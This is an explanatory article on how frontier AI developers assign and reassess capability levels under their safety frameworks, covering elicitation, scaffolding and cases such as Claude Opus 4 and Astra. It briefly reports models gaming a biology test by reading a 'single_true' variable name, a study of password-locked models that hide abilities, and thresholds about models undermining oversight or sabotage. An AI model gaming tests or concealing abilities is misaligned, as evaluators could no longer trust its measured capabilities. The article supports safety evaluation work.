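# Reassessing the capability levels of frontier AI models after elicitation and scaffolding improve

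## Capability levels, elicitation and scaffolding

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe. After testing a model, the company assigns it a capability level, which determines how closely the company guards the model and what it lets users do with it. Companies publish their levels and the matching safeguards in policies called safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has two levels that require special safeguards, High and Critical.

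The tests measure what a model can do at one moment, often shortly before release. People then learn to phrase requests better, connect the model to other software and let it work for longer. A model with unchanged weights can therefore do more a year after its tests than it did during them, and the company has to decide whether the capability level it assigned still holds.

### The if-then form

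A safety framework is essentially a set of conditional promises. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and if necessary must delay release or further development until it does. In the primer's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires the company to offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and to store the model where terrorists are highly unlikely to get hold of it. Secure storage matters because anyone who has a copy of the model may be able to undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

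A capability threshold is a written description of an ability. Nobody can directly check whether a model has reached it. For a threshold about biological weapons, the ideal experiment would give novices the model and basic equipment and see whether they produced a weapon. Testers instead use easier stand-ins, such as questions about biology, and infer the model's ability from the results. A model's capability level is therefore a judgement, and sometimes an openly uncertain one. In a review of two and a half years of its own framework, Anthropic (2026) reported that some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company was unsure whether they had passed it. It applied the stricter safeguards in those cases anyway.

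### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state what level of ability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy would name the test results that signal danger and the protections in force, specify how and when to test, commit the company to a response, including a pause if necessary, and let outsiders check that the company met its commitments. The idea covered improvements made after training from the start, since a footnote extended "scaling" beyond bigger training runs to include better tools, prompting, elicitation and fine-tuning.

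Anthropic's policy, the first of its kind, had taken effect a week earlier, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) credited the design to ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano, and modelled its "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic put its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, and reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate unaided. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "ASL" has referred to a set of safeguards rather than a class of models since October 2024, though many people still speak of "an ASL-3 model".

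OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) noted that three of them already had detailed ones. The December 2025 edition counted twelve, with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA among the newcomers. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe these voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

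The frameworks are still changing and vary in precision. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. The February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause when the company could not put the required safeguards in place, a change that initially troubled Williams and Freund. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading companies had become fuller but sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds.

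### What people add to a model

Training a large language model sets its weights, a very large collection of numbers. A thief who copies the weights has the model. How much of the model's capability users then see depends on elicitation and scaffolding, just as how much of the music on a vinyl record comes out depends on the listener's equipment.

Fine-tuning is the only common addition that changes the weights. It is a short additional round of training on chosen examples. Developers use it to make models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but someone with a stolen copy of a model could use it to make the model stop refusing.

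Elicitation means any effort to get a model to show the most it can do. For example, a model that gets a sum wrong may get it right when prompted to write down each step. METR warns that without a dedicated elicitation effort, tests may significantly underestimate a model, an error called under-elicitation.

Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it act. On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text. In a simple scaffold, the prompt states that the model may write commands. The software scans the model's output for a command, runs it on a computer, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. More elaborate scaffolds add a memory file, a planning stage or other models that check the work. Scaffolding can let a model do more without further training, just as an accountant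 can do more with a computer, a filing cabinet and a colleague to review her drafts.

Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. More of it lets the model reason for longer or make more attempts, which can raise its score, just as an exam candidate usually does better with a whole day than with an hour.

Post-training enhancement is the general name for techniques of this sort, which make a trained model more useful without repeating its main training.

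Developers also use effective compute as a single measure of progress from different causes. Anthropic defined it in 2023 as roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without any improvements in training technique. For example, using three times the computing power three times as efficiently makes a ninefold "effective scaleup", because the old technique would have needed nine times the computing power to train the same model.

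In 2023 Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through measures such as a model's error in predicting text it had not seen before. A new scaffold can let an old model do more, but this error does not reflect the improvement because the model's weights have not changed.

### One frozen model, three uses

Take one model with fixed weights and one job, finding a way into a company's computer network.

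When used as a chatbot, the model explains how such attacks generally work and suggests things for the user to try. It gets no feedback on a failed suggestion until the user reports the failure, so the user's skill limits the result.

A scaffold with a code terminal lets the same model scan the network itself, read the error messages, correct its commands and carry on for hours, so a user with little skill gets much more from it. Anthropic recalls that when it wrote its first policy, language models "were essentially chat interfaces". By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and take long sequences of actions unaided.

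The third arrangement is a team in which one copy of the model draws up a plan, others each take a part of the network, and another checks their work for mistakes. This requires only one model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared ways of running models in safety tests, including one in which a model answered and then criticised its own answer under different instructions. The study used ordinary default scaffolds, without document retrieval or a changing choice of tools, so that the cause of any difference would be clear, but an attacker has no reason to accept those limits.

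A large computing budget also raises the odds of success by allowing more attempts. If a single attempt succeeds one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Real attempts by one model are not fully independent, since it tends to repeat its mistakes. Repetition helps most where success is easy to recognise, as with a break-in. It is harder to tell whether a laboratory recipe works.

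Of the three, the assigned level on paper describes something close to the team. In the excerpts METR collected, OpenAI promises to test with the best scaffolds available, Google DeepMind tries to anticipate the systems that people will probably build with a model, and Microsoft gives a multi-agent set-up as an example of proper elicitation. But METR found commitments to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve frameworks, and even a thorough tester can use only the scaffolds that exist, with the time and money at hand. OpenAI acknowledges this in its framework, where it treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". In practice, a level describes the strongest arrangement that the testers managed to build by the date of the test.

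It is also not entirely clear whether a capability level belongs to a model or to a system built from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines the model with other software to make it ready for use. Companies have assigned levels to both. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI rated High for biological risk in July 2025 according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), was a product with built-in tools. Someone who builds a different agent from a rated model may have made a system that nobody has rated.

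### New, badly tested or later improved

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, Anthropic asked its audience to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of gaining a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed. The comparison fits new AI models well, but old models can also turn out to be more capable than their tests showed. Earlier testing may have failed to elicit a capability the model already had, or someone may have since added scaffolding that extends what it can do. News that "the model can now do X" may refer to any of these three cases, which call for different remedies.

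A new model has new weights and gets its own assessment, so a finding about it does not call decisions about older models into question. For example, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Similarly, Axios reported that scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. Because these are different models, the second score is weak evidence of what GPT-5 could do with a better scaffold.

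Bad testing can miss an ability that the model already has, in which case the level the company assigns is wrong from the start. The model may refuse the questions and the testers may count the refusals as failures, a problem Anthropic described in its first policy, or the testers may give the model poor tools.

When a model's performance improves after testing, its original capability level may still have been right at the time, because the testers competently used the methods then available and someone later found a better one. The better method need not come from the developer, or even from a human. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), more capable models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini that raised its score in all 72 runs. The tasks involved reasoning about other people's beliefs, so the result has no bearing on weapons or hacking, but it shows that a fixed model's performance can depend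 heavily on what others build around it.

One way to distinguish a badly tested model from one that was improved later is to ask whether a competent tester could have got the later result at the time of the assessment, using methods then known and a realistic budget. The answer will often be unclear, because most new scaffolds recombine familiar parts, and a team that had three weeks for its tests might have found the right combination in a fourth. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a rule for deployed models that turned out to be "under-elicited". The term fits a model that was badly tested, but it is much less obvious whether it also fits one that others improved a year later.

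A jailbreak or a change in the outside world can also look like a rise in ability. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. If the testers had already measured a version that did not refuse, they learn from the jailbreak only that a safeguard has failed. Anthropic meant ASL-3 to describe underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not safety training kept the model from using them. But its first framework defined levels by the risk a model adds, so a level also depended partly on conditions outside the model. Anthropic allowed that an ASL-3 model might later drop to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved.

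Reassessing a model's capability level matters mainly because its safeguards depend on that level. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development. Suspicion that a model has reached a level can be enough to prompt work on safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the early evidence on Astra, together with a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment. In Anthropic's first policy, ASL-2 meant protecting the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 meant protecting them against criminal and terrorist groups, making theft expensive even for states, and having experts attack every form of access that customers had. If other people's scaffolds raise a model's capabilities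 past the ASL-3 threshold and nobody reassesses its level, its weights keep the protections that the company chose for a less dangerous model.

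## How a developer places a model at a capability level

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, gives the most explicit account of how a company assigns a capability level. Staff worked out how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe, tested the model for the abilities this would take and wrote up the evidence. Two named officers then made the decision. Anthropic reorganised the policy in February 2026, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind still follow broadly similar steps.

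### From threat model to decision

Version 2.2 had thresholds for two kinds of ability: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and doing AI research unaided. When it took effect, all of Anthropic's models were under the ASL-2 Standard, the company's baseline safeguards, and assessments checked whether ASL-2 was still enough. There was no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic promised to keep testing for them and to work out later what level of ability should require stronger safeguards.

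Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to check whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If so, staff carried out a comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month. To keep the model at ASL-2, they had to satisfy four requirements, which Anthropic called threat model mapping, evaluations, elicitation and forecasting.

In threat model mapping, staff worked out, for each threshold, who might attack, how, what harm would follow and which missing ability was holding the attackers back. The answers determined what to test. For example, if novices who try to make a biological weapon would fail mainly because their experiments go wrong, a test of laboratory troubleshooting is much more informative than a test of textbook knowledge. Staff also had to make a compelling case that they had not left out any threat that carried substantial risk.

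The evaluations had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Staff had to explain the results and check that they reflected the model's abilities rather than a flaw in the tests. Such flaws are easy to miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the models how many of the five were correct, but some interim versions of its models inferred the number from a variable name containing "single_true" in the test software. OpenAI has since retired the test.

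To meet the elicitation requirement, researchers had to show that they couldn't get seriously useful help from the model, even with the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. They tested a version without safety training, since an attacker might jailbreak the model or steal its weights. For the forecast, they informally estimated how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next full round of tests.

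Staff then wrote a Capability Report, in which they had to argue that the model was far enough below the threshold. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, and they made the decision. Before release, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, but the policy did not require either to approve it. Anthropic generally sought expert comments to improve later assessments, and expected to ask for them before deciding only on high-stakes issues.

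If the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, staff wrote a second report on whether the company had put them in place, and the same two officers decided whether it had.

### The burden of proof

If staff could not satisfy the four requirements, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, even if no one had shown that it was dangerous. It would apply the ASL-3 safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not also need ASL-4. Anthropic expected to use this default. In a footnote, it predicted that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

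The default matters because it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A single working exploit proves that a model can write one, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or stopped too early. If a model fails at a task in 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. After 300 failures, the limit falls to 1 percent. These limits apply only to the scaffold and prompts that the testers used, and the model might succeed on its first attempt with a better scaffold.

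Testers can sometimes rule out an ability with less work by showing that the model lacks an easier one. To rule out the AI research thresholds, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. A model that can do those tasks may still be unable to replace a researcher, but testers can no longer use this method to rule that out. Anthropic then had to start testing for the full threshold, which is harder. A model can easily stay in this position for some time while testers finish the harder tests.

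A developer's reason for placing a model at a level also affects what later improvements in elicitation or scaffolding can change. If Anthropic put a model under ASL-3 because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, and a new scaffold later confirms that ability, the model already has the safeguards it needs. Such improvements are more likely to overturn a decision to keep a model at ASL-2, because that decision depends on testers having failed to get dangerous help from the model.

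### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. It is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, rather than rely on a score alone. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

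OpenAI's rules for deciding a model's level include no default like Anthropic's, whose officers asked whether staff had shown that the model had not crossed the line. OpenAI's advisory group asks whether the model has crossed it. If the model scores below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it is not High and recommend no further action. In practice the difference has been smaller, because OpenAI has also placed models at High without proof that they belonged there.

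Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the process works. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that the framework did not discuss the details of OpenAI's capability tests. Accounts also differ on who now does the work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remained.

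Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To define one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities this would require. Before it first releases a new frontier model, it runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each CCL. It also sets an alert threshold for each CCL, intended to warn the company if a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

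An alert obliges Google DeepMind to assess how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and to draw up a response plan, but it does not by itself place the model at the CCL. If the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. If the model has reached a CCL, staff must write a safety case (a reasoned argument that the planned release is acceptably safe), and "the appropriate governance function" must accept it before release.

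The framework's governance section does not name the officers who decide. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the April 2026 version an improvement overall but the governance section thin. It also found that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited external accountability.

The same version introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but fall short of severe. One of these levels concerns a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control, so placing a model at this level doesn't require proof that it would.

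OpenAI and Google DeepMind both allow themselves to consider other companies' models when deciding which safeguards a level requires. Google DeepMind may find a release acceptable partly because another company's public model is equally capable and has few protections. OpenAI would relax its requirements only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to say so publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. A model's level can therefore stay the same while the safeguards it requires change.

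### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect. The threshold in question was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model met this threshold, but the model had more knowledge of such weapons than its predecessors, and Anthropic could not rule out the ability as it had for every earlier model. It did rule out the need for ASL-4.

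Because of the decision, which did not settle the underlying question, Anthropic still applies the ASL-3 protections for these risks. These include classifiers that guard against dangerous use, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from those classifiers, and bug bounties for people who find jailbreaks.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it placed ChatGPT agent at High for biology. At release, it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was treating the system as High out of caution. In June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, OpenAI had already announced stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts.

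This time OpenAI was assessing an agent rather than a model alone. Its framework covers frontier models that it plans to release and "any agentic system" that substantially advances the frontier of capability. So a scaffold can lead to its own assessment, at least when OpenAI builds and deploys it.

### Astra

A year later OpenAI had to decide whether a model had reached Critical, the higher of its two levels. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

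On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It based this on a few days of internal test results and the opinions of experts. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Without waiting to resolve the doubt, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It later explained that it had also begun monitoring all use of the model with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests.

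Over the next three weeks OpenAI gathered the evidence that it published on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. But it might have seen the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test Astra ran code of its own choosing much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

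Experts then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a complete chain of exploits for the browser. When the browser opened a particular HTML file, the chain broke out of the sandbox meant to contain web pages and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, the model combined several flaws it found to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra had reached Critical.

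The expert tests and the two new V8 flaws probably deserve the most weight, since the threshold concerns unknown flaws and ExploitBench uses known ones. But the threshold also refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples involved only a few pieces of software, so OpenAI had to judge that the ability would carry over to others. The published benchmark results are for Astra with the fuller access that OpenAI gives to people working on cyber defence, rather than the version that ordinary customers use. This is the right version for measuring capability, because the restrictions on ordinary users are a safeguard that someone might get round.

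As far as the public record shows, OpenAI was still working out what safeguards a Critical model needed while it was deciding whether Astra had them. In April 2025 it had written that if a model reached Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, OpenAI still described the update as future work. It had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back one large training run until 28 August. On 1 September it placed Astra at Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the model's new safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later.

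Astra's level in biology rests on weaker evidence. OpenAI treats the model as High "precautionarily", based mainly on four tests. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, so all four tests involve troubleshooting or knowledge that people usually gain through lab work. The thresholds reflect how well experts do. Because Astra refuses many of the questions, OpenAI also calculated a second score that counts refusals as correct answers.

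| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

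Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but it passed the one for tacit knowledge only because refusals counted as correct. This scoring is cautious, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests have become too easy to be informative, and it acknowledges that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people might change the conclusion.

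To decide whether Astra had reached Critical in biology, OpenAI used four harder prediction tests as proxies for the ability to design dangerous organisms. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On the test that asked it to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals, it scored at most 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. It acknowledged that most of these thresholds were difficult to set, and called them preliminary.

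OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, as it does in its framework, which is in some tension with using low scores to rule out Critical. A low score can rule it out only if the gap to the threshold is larger than any gain from better elicitation. The gap may well be that large on the coronavirus test, but on another test, of predicting whether altered viral shells would package properly, Astra scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60.

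In the third area, AI self-improvement, OpenAI placed Astra below High. A model can therefore have three different placements at once, each based on its own evidence.

### Risk reports in place of safety levels

Until February 2026, Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, replaced this structure with arguments for safety and regular Risk Reports. The details below come from version 3.4 (July 2026).

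Anthropic still lists capability thresholds, and for each one it now gives its own plans and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry. One threshold covers models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the developer's products or steal the model's weights. The developer can choose how to make the argument.

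Anthropic made the change because it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It concedes that the flexibility has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment looks like. It would like third parties to eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which is broader than the old Capability Report on whether a model was far enough below a threshold. It covers all the models the company has publicly deployed, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic has to estimate how much risk remains after its safeguards and discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold. It must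 also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now explicitly approve the report. If a report covers models past the company's threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits so much that outsiders could not properly judge the overall risk, Anthropic must have at least one outside reviewer comment publicly on the report.

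The burden of proof is less clear than it was in version 2.2, where Anthropic promised to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. In version 3.4, the demand for a strong argument is part of the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. It commits more firmly to publishing its reasoning and to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Some of the new thresholds, however, require little proof. The one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings applies once it is "plausible" that a company's AI systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely.

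The new arrangement has a clear advantage for a model that has been on the market for a year, because a Risk Report has to cover every publicly deployed model. This gives Anthropic a regular occasion to consider whether a new scaffold has made an older model more dangerous. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could leave an existing model alone if a preliminary assessment found no notable gain in ability.

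## How testers draw out a model's abilities, and what they miss

A model may fail a test because the testers made mistakes, so much of elicitation is finding faults in the test before anyone treats a failure as reassuring.

### Setting up the test

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model can break into a computer on a practice network. The model might refuse, so the testers use a copy without safety training or fine-tune the refusals away. Then they look for prompts that help it succeed. They may ask the model to write out its reasoning before it acts (chain-of-thought prompting), tell it to split the job into parts, or show it a few solved examples.

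The testers also supply tools and a scaffold. In guidelines written mainly for testing whether models can work unaided, METR (2024) asked for at least a chance to reason in writing, a command line whose output the model can read, and a way to manage tasks too long for the model to take in at once. It also asked companies with several versions of a model or scaffold to use whichever performs best.

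Next, the testers tune the scaffold on practice tasks. They run the model, read the records of what it did, fix what went wrong and run it again. They take the final score from a separate set of test tasks, because a scaffold tuned on particular tasks may work well only on those. If the model does much better on the practice tasks than on the test tasks, METR advises also trying a scaffold less closely fitted to the practice tasks.

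Testers also give each attempt a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Some models submit an answer without checking it, even with plenty of tokens left. Others check every step so carefully that they run out before finishing. A scaffold can help models that submit too early by showing them how many tokens remain and prompting them to check their work.

### Counting repeated attempts

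If the model breaks in on 20 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 89 percent. Which figure better describes the model's ability to break in depends on whether the attacker gets one attempt or ten.

The higher figure applies to an attacker who can fail repeatedly with little consequence, such as someone testing exploits on their own copy of the target software. The 20 percent figure matters more if each failed attempt might alert the defenders. It also applies to someone who must pick one of ten sets of laboratory instructions without knowing which are correct.

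The calculation also doesn't work with an average over different tasks. A model that averages 20 percent may always solve the same fifth of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case repeated attempts add nothing. Testers have to run each task several times to find out whether this is happening.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the scaffold. In an early Anthropic test of how well a model could work unaided, the model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The warning line was a pass on at least half of the five tasks, which meant three. A model with a 20 percent success rate on every task would reach that line about 99 percent of the time, but only about 6 percent of the time if it had one attempt per task.

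### Deciding which failures are real

After the test, someone has to read the failed attempts. METR sorts the causes into three groups, and testers treat each differently.

"Spurious" failures are weak evidence about a model's ability and are easy to fix. The scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may refuse, wrongly claim that it can't use the internet, or do half the job and suggest that someone else finish it. A careful person with no expertise in the subject can usually spot such a failure, and it tends to recur in the same direction. For example, if a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, the failure is probably spurious, but if it errs in both directions, its judgement is probably poor, which is a real limitation.

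Testers should correct every spurious failure, even during the final test. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the attempt as a success. OpenAI applied the same logic in its second biology score for Astra, which counted refusals as correct answers.

"Real" failures have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea or lose track of information from earlier in a task. Testers should try to overcome these failures on the practice tasks, but must not correct any that appear in the final test.

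METR calls the remaining group of failures "tradeoffs". These failures are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on another. For example, telling a model to check its work less helps when it keeps running out of tokens but hurts when it is careless. Testers may either correct such failures in the final test or do their best to fix them on the practice tasks and accept those that remain.

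This sorting lets testers estimate what moderate effort would achieve without making all of that effort themselves. It also gives them a lot of discretion. According to METR's *autonomy evals guide*, the result may be too high if testers wrongly treat some failures as spurious. A tester who wants a low score is tempted to err in the other direction, so METR says that excluding or rerunning attempts should never lower the total.

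Odd patterns in the scores can reveal other faults. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, the instructions may be ambiguous, the software may be crashing, or a lucky guess may earn a high score. Failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. Unexpected success on very hard tasks may mean the model guessed well or saw the solutions in training.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three groups behave as described. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

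### How much effort is enough

Testers could keep improving a scaffold indefinitely, so they need a standard for when to stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy based that standard on what a realistic attacker could get from the model with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, Anthropic promised to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. Researchers did not have to match an attacker's spending, but they needed "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". A team with a few weeks for testing might therefore have to estimate what a criminal group could do in a year.

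METR aims at a similar target, the abilities that people could probably reach with a plausible amount of further work. It also asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to do much better on the test tasks. Ideally, another team then checks this by trying to do better.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains how to tell whether an elicitation technique has worked. Researchers who follow its checklist establish a proper baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and make sure that test answers have not leaked into their tuning material. They report techniques that failed as well as those that helped, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. The checklist also includes advice on prompts, tools and scaffolds, though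 the institute treats the more intuitive parts as norms that are still developing.

The institute pays more attention than METR does to differences between attackers. Some can build a complicated scaffold, some know enough biology or computer security to judge the model's answers, and some can afford to run many copies at once, so a single score can't represent all of them.

The two approaches complement each other. METR's guidelines help a team derive a defensible score from failed attempts, and the institute's checklist helps different teams learn from one another. But the institute admits that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Someone retesting an older model therefore can't assume that a scaffold built for a newer one will bring out its best performance.

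### Anthropic's gaps in 2024

Companies have sometimes left out even well-known techniques. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". Best-of-N means generating several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic said it had noted these gaps in its internal Capability Report and had begun to track them systematically. It also said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

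A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the policy, later gave a different account in an online discussion. He wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to push them over.

The company's statement, taken literally, concerns how much ability the tests missed, and judging by the reply, they missed quite a lot. The reply is instead a defense of the decision, which is the better argument. If a model is far below a threshold, even a poor test can support the right capability level. But the testers relied partly on the same tests to estimate how far below it the model was, and the argument gets weaker as models improve. By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and at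 that point an omission of this kind could have changed the result.

Lack of time was probably part of the problem. Anthropic also disclosed that it finished its latest evaluations three days late, and said the delay gave staff time to improve their elicitation. It extended the time between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

### Experiments with hidden abilities

Nobody knows how much of an ordinary model's ability testers have missed. Researchers can test elicitation methods by hiding an ability they know a model has and seeing which methods recover it.

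Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They could then measure the full ability with the password and try to recover it without the password. They counted an ability as hidden if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the tester did not know which one. A prompt asking a model to translate French as a professional would is reasonable, but one that includes a French dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies much of the ability.

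Fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

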